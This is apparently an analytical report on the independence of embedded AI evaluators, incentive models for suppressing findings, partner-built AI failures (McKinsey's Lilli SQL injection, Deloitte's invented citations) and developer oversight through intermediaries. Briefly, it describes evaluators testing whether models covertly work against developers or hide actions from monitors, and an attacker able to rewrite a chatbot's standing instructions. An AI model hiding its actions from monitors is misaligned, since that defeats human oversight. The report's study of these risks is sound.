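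That explanation is plausible, since competitors would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But it leaves readers with METR's conclusion, a table of what METR could and could not discuss, and little of the reasoning. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to examine it. By contrast, in the spring METR assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No redacted information was important to that report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

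METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to update the public version. A record of published criticism is probably the best evidence that an evaluator will speak up, and Accenture has had little time to build one.

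### OpenAI's four assessors and the fight over publication

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. None of the four is a large consultancy. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

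Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

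This rule could protect OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. It also weakens one of the main advantages of being inside OpenAI. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team skipped a safety check, Apollo knows where to look but still needs a document or a data log to prove it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. But he argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access, because OpenAI gives each assessor only the access needed for a particular study.

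| Arrangement | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Comparable to an employee's | Not settled when Anthropic announced the agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Its findings, after redactions in set categories; it may criticise the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports, after redactions; conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts independently |

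Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

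The two sides had also discussed having a developer's employees observe the evaluators, and stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observation might make staff less willing to talk. A ban on working at two developers at once would make each evaluator more dependent on the developer that gave it access. By mid-November METR had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently does not cover whole organisations, though it may apply to individual staff.

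Developers have more reason to worry about their secrets when a consultancy evaluates them. Accenture builds systems with OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Anthropic's, and its sales teams would find early knowledge of any developer's plans useful. Anthropic therefore has good reason to restrict what Faculty's evaluators may tell their colleagues, as well as what they may tell the public.

### Evaluators with nothing to sell have ties too

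Many nonprofit evaluators get their money and staff from the same circles as the developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the Forum's twelve member organisations. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had the same links with the organisations that inspected them.

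*Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines one such link. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety groups. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The investigation found no evidence that his job had influenced the funder's grants, but it also found no mechanism to prevent such influence.

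Bak-Coleman's later article identifies gaps in AEF-1. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether an evaluator's staff also work for the developer, but not about whether they have recently left it or hope to be hired by it. The team behind METR's November assessment could therefore correctly answer "No" even though one member was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the discussions itself, so readers could learn of them. Bak-Coleman would still close the gap, and notes that a leading scientific journal asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

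Goodfire has a different kind of tie. OpenAI has let Goodfire into its offices, but its rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may own part of it. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. Some readers would trust METR less after learning about the job discussions, but probably more readers would trust Accenture less after learning that it sells the model it is judging.

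The two kinds of conflict also differ in how easily they could be removed. METR could take a person with a job offer off the project. It also needs developers' money less, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Accenture's conflict, however, comes from a line of business that it intends to expand.

### When does it pay to bury a finding?

A simple model shows how these arrangements affect an evaluator's incentives. Suppose a consultancy discovers that a model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. If the firm publishes this, there is a chance *q* that it will lose business worth *B*. If it says nothing, there is a chance *p* that somebody will expose its silence, which would cost it *L* in lost clients, lawsuits and reputation. A firm that cared only about money would suppress the finding when

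*q* × *B* > *p* × *L*.

In a hypothetical case where *q* is 10%, *B* is $200 million and *L* is $300 million, publishing has an expected cost of 10% × $200 million, or $20 million, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × $300 million. Publishing therefore has the lower expected cost only if *p* is more than 20 ÷ 300, or about 6.7%.

Suppose $50 million of the business at risk comes from the evaluation contract and $150 million from building systems with the developer's models. The table shows how four reforms would change the lowest chance of exposure at which honesty pays.

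| Reform | Term it changes | Honesty pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7% |
| A pooled fund pays for the evaluation | *B* falls to $150 million | 5% |
| The evaluator gives up its other business with the developer | *B* falls to $50 million | 1.7% |
| Protection from retaliation | *q* falls to 5% | 3.3% |
| Heavy penalties for concealment | *L* rises to $600 million | 3.3% |

With these figures, ending the other business does far more for independence than changing who pays for the evaluation. If most of the money came from the evaluation contract instead, a pooled fund would matter more. Accenture's real figures are unknown, but the example shows why Anthropic's preferred funding would solve only part of the problem.

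Other reforms raise *p*. If two other evaluators examined the same model, and each had an independent 5% chance of finding the fault and exposing the firm's silence, *p* would be 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. That is high enough to make honesty the better choice for the firm in the original example, whereas the 5% from a single other evaluator is not. The right to publish, direct contact with the board and public criticism of redactions also make exposure more likely. Tech Policy Press recommends a protected channel for assessors to report interference, which would raise *p*, and sanctions on companies that retaliate, which would lower *q*.

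An evaluator that sells the model can lose business after a bad report even if the developer doesn't retaliate. Accenture's clients might read the report and cancel their Claude projects, so *q* would stay above zero whatever Anthropic promised. Accenture can reduce the loss by moving those clients to another developer's model, and might even earn fees for doing so. A consultancy that worked with only one developer would be in a worse position.

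For a nonprofit, *B* may be future access more than sales, and for an individual evaluator it might be a job. METR, for example, needs access to developers' models and offices to do its work, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address the fear of losing future access.

The model leaves out a lot, including the many researchers who would publish a serious finding however much it hurt their employer. An evaluator can also be biased without deciding to hide anything. It may run fewer tests in an awkward area, accept a convenient explanation or write "some concerns" where another would write "serious concerns". Nobody can expose a finding that the evaluator never made, so *p* is close to zero for a test that it chose not to run. The power to choose tests is therefore as important as the power to publish results. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities within the training run that the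 two organisations agreed on.

### What happened when Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their auditors

The best evidence on such incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor known for strictness could expect to lose work.

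Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator across 473 factories. The 240 control factories went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

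Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same auditing firms also made fewer of these false reports under the new system than under the old one, so a difference in which auditors took part does not fully explain the improvement.

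The more truthful reports gave factories a reason to clean up, and their emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions typically vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The reforms changed several parts of the model at once. Random assignment and the central fund meant that a factory could no longer punish an honest auditor by taking its business elsewhere, which lowered *q* and *B*. The repeat measurements raised *p*, and the accuracy payments made a false report more expensive. Because the researchers introduced most of these changes as a package, the trial can't show how well a central fund would have worked by itself. Changing only how Anthropic pays Accenture would probably have a smaller effect than the Gujarat reforms did.

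### Why a financial auditor could not accept these terms

Financial auditors face a similar temptation, and the law limits it mostly by restricting their other business. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but had separated from it by then.)

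The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company various other services, including the design of its financial information systems. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. An auditor must also wait a year before auditing a company whose top finance staff recently came from its audit team, a gap like the one Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. The European Union also bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and generally limits the fees for those it allows to 70% of the average audit fee over three years.

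Accenture's main conflict differs slightly because it earns most of its Claude revenue from its own clients rather than from Anthropic. American rules also bar an auditor from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits, though it may buy the company's products as an ordinary customer. If a similar rule applied to firms that evaluate AI developers, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic while using Claude Code in its own offices, but not while selling Claude jointly with Anthropic.

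Ernst & Young broke the rules on auditor independence in the 1990s by auditing the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants installed PeopleSoft's software for clients and the two firms promoted each other's services. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months and ordered it to give up about $1.7 million in audit fees. The judge penalized the firm for the relationship itself; the regulator had not alleged that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. An AI consultancy that evaluates a developer while installing its models is in much the same position.

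Companies pay their financial auditors directly, though in the United States a committee of the company's board must choose the auditor and approve its fees. Anthropic singled out direct payment as a less than ideal part of the Accenture agreement. Financial regulators allow direct payment but forbid auditors from doing joint business with the companies they audit.

It is less clear how much other business harms audits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that, among American companies in financial distress, auditors who earned high fees for other services were no less willing to warn that a company might fail. The paper suggests that fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation kept the auditors honest. In terms of the model, *p* × *L* outweighed *q* × *B*. That offers Accenture some support, since it too has a valuable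 reputation to protect, but investors could also sue financial auditors, and bankruptcies tended to expose the auditors' mistakes.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An engineer in Gujarat could repeat a measurement at the same chimney, and the law set a limit on pollution. AI evaluators often have neither advantage. Another laboratory can't repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and experts may disagree about what the result means. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about the July models, they were applying a threshold that Anthropic had written for itself. A biased evaluator could easily present its bias as a reasonable difference of opinion, so *p* is probably lower in AI than in pollution control.

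Random assignment would also be hard to copy, because Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors to share among them, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to evaluate them. Tech Policy Press suggests rotating assessors who work with a single AI company, to keep them from becoming dependent on it. Financial auditors rotate too, but the accounting rules they use are much the same from one company to the next. An embedded evaluator may need months to learn how one developer trains and monitors its models, and that knowledge would be lost when the evaluator left. A developer might also object to an evaluator who knows its secrets moving to a competitor.

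A shortage of evaluators is the best practical argument for letting Accenture take part. If the Forum's condition excluded every large consultancy, some developers might have too few evaluators, at least for a while. One compromise would let Accenture run tests but never be the only evaluator of an important risk. Anthropic already works with METR and SecureBio, though there is no public list of which evaluator covers what. If Accenture alone tested a safeguard, METR's work elsewhere would not raise *p*.

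Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish factories, and the law required the audits. Embedded evaluators work largely at the developer's invitation. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic and other developers have promised to work with outside evaluators under an agreement with the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence, but that promise does not give Accenture or METR the powers of a bank examiner. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

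## How well do partner-delivered systems work, and what has gone wrong?

A benefits agency choosing between a consultancy and its own staff to build its assistant would want to know how both kinds of project have turned out, because even an honest evaluation of Claude would not tell it which to choose. The agency will most likely come across the claim that projects with outside partners succeed twice as often as in-house ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Individual failures are better documented, though the documented cases come mostly from work that outsiders can inspect.

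### The claim that partnerships succeed twice as often

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) found that tools from external partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for internally built tools. The report comes from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

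"Partnership" here includes buying a supplier's tool as well as developing one together. A company that bought contract-review software from a start-up would count alongside one that hired Accenture for a year. A hybrid category covered companies whose own teams worked with a supplier, but the researchers had too little data to give it a figure. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) explains why such categories are awkward. An organisation can buy a working system, develop its own or assemble one from standard components, and a split into "build" and "buy" means counting assembled systems as one or the other.

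The meaning of success is also unclear. In one part of the report, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In that part, 20% of organisations had piloted a specialised tool and 5% had succeeded with one, a success rate of 25%. The partnership comparison gives success rates of 67% and 33%, which cannot average to 25%, so it must use a looser definition of success or a different set of projects.

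The two figures may not be success rates. Their table labels them as percentages of deployments, and they add up to almost exactly 100, as shares of all successful projects would. Challapally and colleagues say they saw far more in-house projects than partnerships but have no precise totals. Suppose there were nine successes, six of them partnerships. If companies had attempted 15 partnerships and 30 in-house projects, the success rates would be 40% and 10%. With ten attempts of each, they would be 60% and 30%. The true gap in success rates could be much larger or smaller than the published one.

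The number of projects may also have been very small. Wiblin, who presents a critique of the report for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that 5% of 52 organisations is only two or three. Suppose the partnership comparison rested on 12 projects, six with partners and six without, and half of the 12 succeeded. Even if partners made no difference, the partnered projects would have at least four of the six successes about 28% of the time by chance.

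Fortune (2025) exaggerated the gap, reporting that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as partnerships, when the report's figures imply half as often. The report's most famous claim, that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, is no better supported. The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, in a post that circulates as *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, wrote that he had read the document several times without working out where the 95% came from.

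Wiblin also notes that all four authors work on AI agents or the frameworks for them, which the report advises companies to buy. They may well believe the advice, but they were not neutral. To their credit, they warn that companies that choose partners may differ from others in skill and appetite for risk, and that the correlation does not prove that partnerships cause success. Few people who quoted the 67% repeated that warning.

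### Surveys from firms that sell the work

Three other surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Reuters Insights, a commercial research division, produced *The Six Percent Report* with Scale AI, which sells AI services to large organisations. Reuters journalists had no part in the work. Consultancies ran the other two surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, and BCG surveyed organisations that were using or trying out generative AI.

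| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Insights and Scale AI | 494 senior decision-makers at large organisations | AI in most business functions, over half of pilots in production, and progress well ahead of the firm's own targets | Hybrid projects made up 41% of successful firms' best deployments, against 14% in the broader sample |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, for McKinsey | 92 "high performers" and 1,429 other respondents | At least 5% of operating profit credited to AI, and "significant" value | Nearly half of high performers had built some software with AI instead of buying it, against 31% of the others |
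| BCG | 270 organisations in 15 sectors | Reported satisfaction and cost savings | Organisations that mixed in-house teams and vendors were more satisfied; those using only in-house teams saved less |

None of these results supports handing a project over to a partner entirely. The Reuters Insights survey is the least encouraging for integrators. According to *6% of Enterprises Are Making AI Work*, a summary of the report by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, the successful firms were less likely than others to develop a system jointly with a single vendor. They liked implementation partnerships least. In these, the client sets the plan and the vendor configures the product, as in much of an integrator's ordinary work. Ready-made tools also did badly, accounting for 6% of the successful deployments and 15% of the stalled ones.

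The sponsor, Scale AI, is itself a specialist vendor and drew a more favorable conclusion. Its *Only 6% of enterprises have made AI work across the business* lists working with "specialist vendor partners" among the traits of successful firms and leaves out the finding about hybrids.

Only 32 firms met all three of the survey's criteria, so the 41% of them that relied on a hybrid is about 13 firms. The margin of error runs from roughly 26% to 58%, which is still well above 14%, so the difference is probably real. But the survey shows how successful firms built their systems, while a client needs to know how often each way of building succeeds. If 14% of the 494 firms relied on a hybrid for their best deployment, that would be about 69 firms, and more than 50 of them did not meet all three criteria. The third criterion is also easier to meet for firms that set themselves easy targets.

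McKinsey's result is more believable than most because it does little to sell McKinsey's services. Van der Veken, a senior partner, says many leaders used to assume they needed an outside partner to move quickly and now ask what they would need to build tools themselves. But the question was about buying software products, and a company that builds its own may still pay consultants to help.

In BCG's survey, more than three-quarters of the organisations that used vendors wanted a clearer idea of the vendors' quality and of what they were paying for. Of the clients that paid vendors by results, 84% reported savings, compared with 67% of those that paid a fixed price. This is mildly encouraging for the outcome-based fees that Ode wants to charge, but clients may simply choose such contracts for projects where savings are easy to count.

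### Why none of this shows that the partner made the difference

Companies do not choose partners at random. In the Reuters Insights survey, 81% of the successful firms were extremely confident in their data, compared with 34% of the broader sample. An organisation with well-kept records may also be better at choosing and managing a contractor.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success at a company with good data and a 20% chance at one with poor data, whoever builds it. If 80% of partner projects but only 30% of in-house projects are at companies with good data, partners will succeed 52% of the time and in-house teams 32% of the time. A survey would show a gap of 20 percentage points even though using a partner made no difference.

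The bias could also make consultancies look worse than they are, if companies do the easy projects themselves and hire consultancies for the ones their own engineers could not manage.

To test fairly whether partners help, researchers would need to assign them at random to some of a group of similar projects. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be expensive. The trial of Nava's benefits chatbot used random assignment, but it compared caseworkers' accuracy with and without the chatbot's answers. It is good evidence that one contractor built something useful, but it doesn't show whether a state agency could have built it just as well.

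The four surveys are also of limited use for judging safety, because they all measure deployment, money or satisfaction, and none counts wrong answers, leaked records or people harmed. An AI assistant for benefits claimants could be in full use, save the agency money and satisfy its managers while misinforming one claimant in 50. The best evidence of such failures comes from individual cases.

### Public chatbots from outside suppliers

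New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's Azure AI service. Reporters from The Markup tested it in March 2024 and found that it gave illegal advice. It told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city had paid for the system, but business owners who followed the advice risked the penalty. The city would probably have found the problem before launch if its lawyers had tested the chatbot on a few dozen questions with known answers.

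In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents built by a start-up named AllHere under a contract worth up to $6 million. Within about three months AllHere had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had already paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. A former AllHere manager also alleged that the system had shared pupils' data with outside companies unnecessarily. Testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed AllHere's financial problems. The district needed to check the company's accounts and have a plan for running the system without AllHere.

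Both systems used models that are now well out of date. A current model would probably make fewer legal mistakes, but it wouldn't have kept AllHere in business.

### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an internal chat and search tool that McKinsey built for its staff of more than 43,000 and launched in 2023. Consultants use it in their work for clients, and it is a rare chance to see how well a large consultancy secures its own AI system.

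On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall set an automated agent to attack Lilli, without giving it a password. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the attack. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 addresses where Lilli accepted requests, 22 of which did not require a login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database commands. The agent could insert its own commands by altering a field name, a very old kind of attack called SQL injection. Within two hours it could read and change the entire database.

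CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files that it could access. The database also contained the standing instructions for how Lilli's models should cite sources and what they should refuse. An intruder could have rewritten these without changing the program's code. Consultants might then have passed distorted advice to clients, with little reason to suspect their own firm's tool.

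CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March and published its account on 9 March, after McKinsey had closed the gaps. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The two accounts are compatible if CodeWall's figures describe what an intruder could have reached rather than what the agent opened. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from an alarming story. It did not publish the exact commands, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, so outsiders can't check every detail. Neither side reported any loss to a client.

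D'Angelo, whose company also works in AI security, calls the incident an ordinary software failure that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right, so safety tests of the models would not have helped. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's internal scanners had found nothing in more than two years. A tester who tried each of the 200 addresses without logging in would have found the 22 open ones in an afternoon. McKinsey could also have limited the damage by preventing the part of the program that saved searches from editing the models' instructions.

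Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* pairs the Lilli case with another exposure from early 2026, in which databases of logged interactions, including people's voices, were left open. The owner secured them soon after the person who discovered them reported the problem. Because AI systems often log every conversation, an unsecured database can reveal far more about people than it would have a few years ago.

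### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's best-known failures involve its own use of AI to write reports. They are good evidence about whether its checks work when AI does part of the job, but limited evidence about its ability to build a system for a client.

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to carry out an assurance review of the system the department uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte's job was to tell the government how far it could rely on the system. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found that it cited academic papers that did not exist, and told the press. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

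The employment department had considered the use of AI in advance. According to a document released by Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte submitted a proposal that set out the tools, the risks and ways to reduce those risks. The employment department then agreed to the use of a set of tools based on an OpenAI model for technical work, such as reading code and mapping how the system operated. The tools ran on the department's own secure systems.

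HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* quotes correspondence between the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and Deloitte about the errors in Deloitte's report. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it confirmed that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. It told officials that the tools were MyAssist and ChatGPT, but the corrected report mentioned only the approved tools.

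The approval process therefore dealt with the use of AI that looked risky, but the errors came from a use that looked like clerical work. Deloitte could have caught the false references by looking each one up, and the invented quotation by checking it against the judgment.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. It refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's value. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported in December that the government had also begun to review Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. The Department of Finance has since added clauses on AI to its standard work orders for consultants. If a client agrees to the use of AI, the consultant must use only approved systems, keep detailed records and check the output, a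 step that would have caught the errors in Deloitte's report whichever tool made them.

### Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

A similar problem came to light in Canada within weeks. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of doctors and nurses, which it published in May 2025. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find. The reporter, Justin Brake, had contacted people named as their authors, including Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing. She said her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study that the plan attributed to it and had never had the financial data for one.

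Two of the false citations, to research that did not exist, supported claims that staff bonuses save costs in the longer term and that recruiting locally is usually the cheapest strategy. Both claims may be true, but a health minister deciding how to spend a recruitment budget would have believed that research backed them.

Deloitte said it stood firmly behind its recommendations and was "fully responsible for the quality of our work" (The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). The health department also stands by the plan, saying that its main value is a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but not of the claims about recruitment. The AI model that produced the citations is not publicly known. No information about a refund was public when Fortune (2025) covered the case in late November.

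Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the province's accounting regulator decided in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate a complaint about the plan. The regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a separate consulting company. Readers of the plan would have had trouble noticing the difference, since the name on it was just "Deloitte".

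### Who finds the failures

In most of these cases, people outside both the client and the supplier discovered the fault. Journalists tested New York's chatbot and traced the Canadian citations, an academic read the Australian report, and a security company broke into Lilli. The faults were also fairly simple. Nobody needed access to a model's inner workings to find them, and in each case a check costing far less than the project would have revealed the problem. These cases might suggest that consultancies mostly fail at basic checks.

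That may be true, but we would expect the same pattern if outsiders could find only simple faults in public places. Anyone can question a public chatbot or look up a reference in a published report, but nobody outside a bank can examine the agent that a consultancy built for its loan department. False citations are also unusually easy to prove, because a reader only has to check whether the paper exists. If AI had instead led Deloitte to misjudge which nurses were likely to resign, the mistake might never have been discovered.

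News coverage can make internal agents look much safer than published reports, even when both fail equally often, if outsiders discover fewer of the agents' failures. Suppose there are 50 serious failures among 1,000 reports and 50 among 1,000 agents. If outsiders discover half of the failures in the reports but only one in 50 of those in the agents, the public will hear of 25 bad reports and one bad agent.

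Clients often have little wish to disclose a failure, because doing so also admits that they chose the wrong supplier or did not check the work. In Newfoundland and Labrador, officials sent Deloitte the government's draft reply to questions about the false citations, and Deloitte asked for a small change, according to internal emails that Brake obtained. The health department says that it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timing of its review. The minister was uncomfortable with the draft and wrote her own.

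On the other hand, a well-known firm's mistakes are more likely to be reported. A false reference in a Deloitte report makes international news, while the same mistake by a five-person consultancy or a government's own staff may not. Invented sources were found in another major Newfoundland and Labrador policy document, on education, only weeks before those in the health plan. Nobody can say whether Deloitte's work was worse than the alternatives without knowing how many reports it wrote in 2025 and how many contained errors.

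Governments could supply some of the missing numbers. The United States keeps an inventory of federal uses of AI, and Britain publishes records of the algorithms its public bodies use. *From the firm- to the application-level* draws many of its examples from these registers. If they also recorded who built each system and every serious error found in it, a benefits agency could compare contractors' work with that of in-house teams, including projects that never made the news.

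## What can the developer still see and stop once a partner delivers the system?

Public registers of errors would help developers as well as clients, because developers may know very little about the systems that partners build with their models. If a consultancy builds the benefits assistant, the developer may not learn what the assistant is for, who uses it or how often it goes wrong. How much the developer can still see and stop depends mostly on who holds the account and whose computers run the model.

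### What reaches the client

A developer gives its customers a description of the model, its known weaknesses, notices of changes and a usage policy, which sets out what they may use the model for. These go to whoever holds the account, so if that is the integrator, the agency sees only what the integrator passes on. The integrator will probably pass on a retirement date, since ignoring it would break the assistant, but may not pass on a warning that the model handles long documents badly, particularly if it has already promised the agency that the model can read 200-page case files.

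Notices are also easy to miss after the handover, when the developer's emails may go to a consultant who has moved to another project. The agency can prevent this by putting its own staff on the mailing list from the start.

The developer's usage policy reaches the client agency through a series of contracts. The integrator accepts the policy, puts matching terms into its contract with the agency, and relies on the agency to make its staff follow them. The wording can weaken at each step, so a rule that a person must review every benefits decision might reach caseworkers as a general request to use AI responsibly.

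The developer's standard safeguards can also be wrong for a particular client. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. It could do so only because it heard about the refusals.

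### What comes back to the developer

Developers want to know how people use their models, whether anyone is misusing them, and what has gone wrong. They get much of this information automatically from customers who sign up directly, because those customers' requests pass through the developer's own computers. When an intermediary delivers the system, the developer can lose this information in several ways.

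A cloud company that resells a model may run it on its own computers without sharing customers' requests with the developer. The developer then knows how much customers use the model, because it is paid for that use, but may have to rely on the cloud company to look for misuse. Someone the developer has banned could also try to regain access through a cloud account.

Some clients, such as hospitals and banks, ask for agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. A filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the developer can't look back over a month of requests for a pattern or read the conversation after a complaint. The client may still have good reason to want such an agreement. CodeWall could reach the messages in McKinsey's Lilli only because McKinsey had stored them.

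Consultancies owe their clients confidentiality. If the benefits assistant revealed one claimant's income to another, the integrator might need the agency's permission to show the developer the conversation, and the agency might not want outsiders to see it. Without the conversation, the developer would struggle to reproduce the fault. A contract clause, agreed in advance, that let the integrator report faults with personal details removed would solve much of this.

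Subcontractors add more steps between a complaint and the developer. When the company Amplifi put Nava's benefits chatbot into its own web tool, a caseworker's complaint might have had to pass through both firms to reach the model's developer. Suppose an agency hears of 200 problems a year, and the agency, its integrator and a subcontractor each pass on half of what they hear. The developer would hear of 25. This can happen without any firm hiding anything, since each may reasonably think that a problem is minor or that it has already fixed it.

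Pooling clients in one account also hides misuse. An integrator might serve 40 clients through one account, with each client making 50,000 requests a month. If someone at one client makes 500 attempts in a month to extract other people's records, those attempts are 1% of the client's requests but only 0.025% of the account's. The integrator can make the pattern easier to see by adding an anonymous client code to each request.

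### Which controls survive an intermediary

The table shows how a developer's usual means of control change with the arrangement, though individual contracts vary.

| Means of control | The client has its own account with the developer | An integrator or cloud company holds the account | The model runs on the client's closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer can enforce them directly | The intermediary has to pass them on and enforce them | They still apply, but the developer may never see a breach |
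| Customer checks | The developer checks the client | The developer checks the intermediary, which checks the client | The developer may know the client but not the individual users |
| Refusals trained into the model | They work | They work, unless further training weakens them | They work, unless further training weakens them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | It depends on who runs the model | The client may control them |
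| Suspension | It stops one client | It may stop all the intermediary's clients | The developer may be able only to withhold new versions |

The refusals the developer trains into the model are the only control that works much the same way everywhere. But they are hard to adjust for one client, and the model can base them only on what is in the conversation. A model asked to sort a list of names by neighbourhood cannot tell whether the user is planning a vaccination campaign or a police operation. The usage policy can set different rules for those uses, but somebody has to find out which one is happening.

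Suspending an integrator's account is a powerful measure, but a developer would understandably hesitate to use it over one client's misuse. If the integrator had 40 clients, the other 39 would lose their systems too, and one of them might be a hospital. The developer would have a more useful threat if the integrator could cut off a single client within hours and had promised in its contract to do so.

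A developer can also restrict its most dangerous models to organisations it has approved. It then doesn't have to detect misuse among millions of customers, but it still has to rely on each approved organisation to control its own people.

### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

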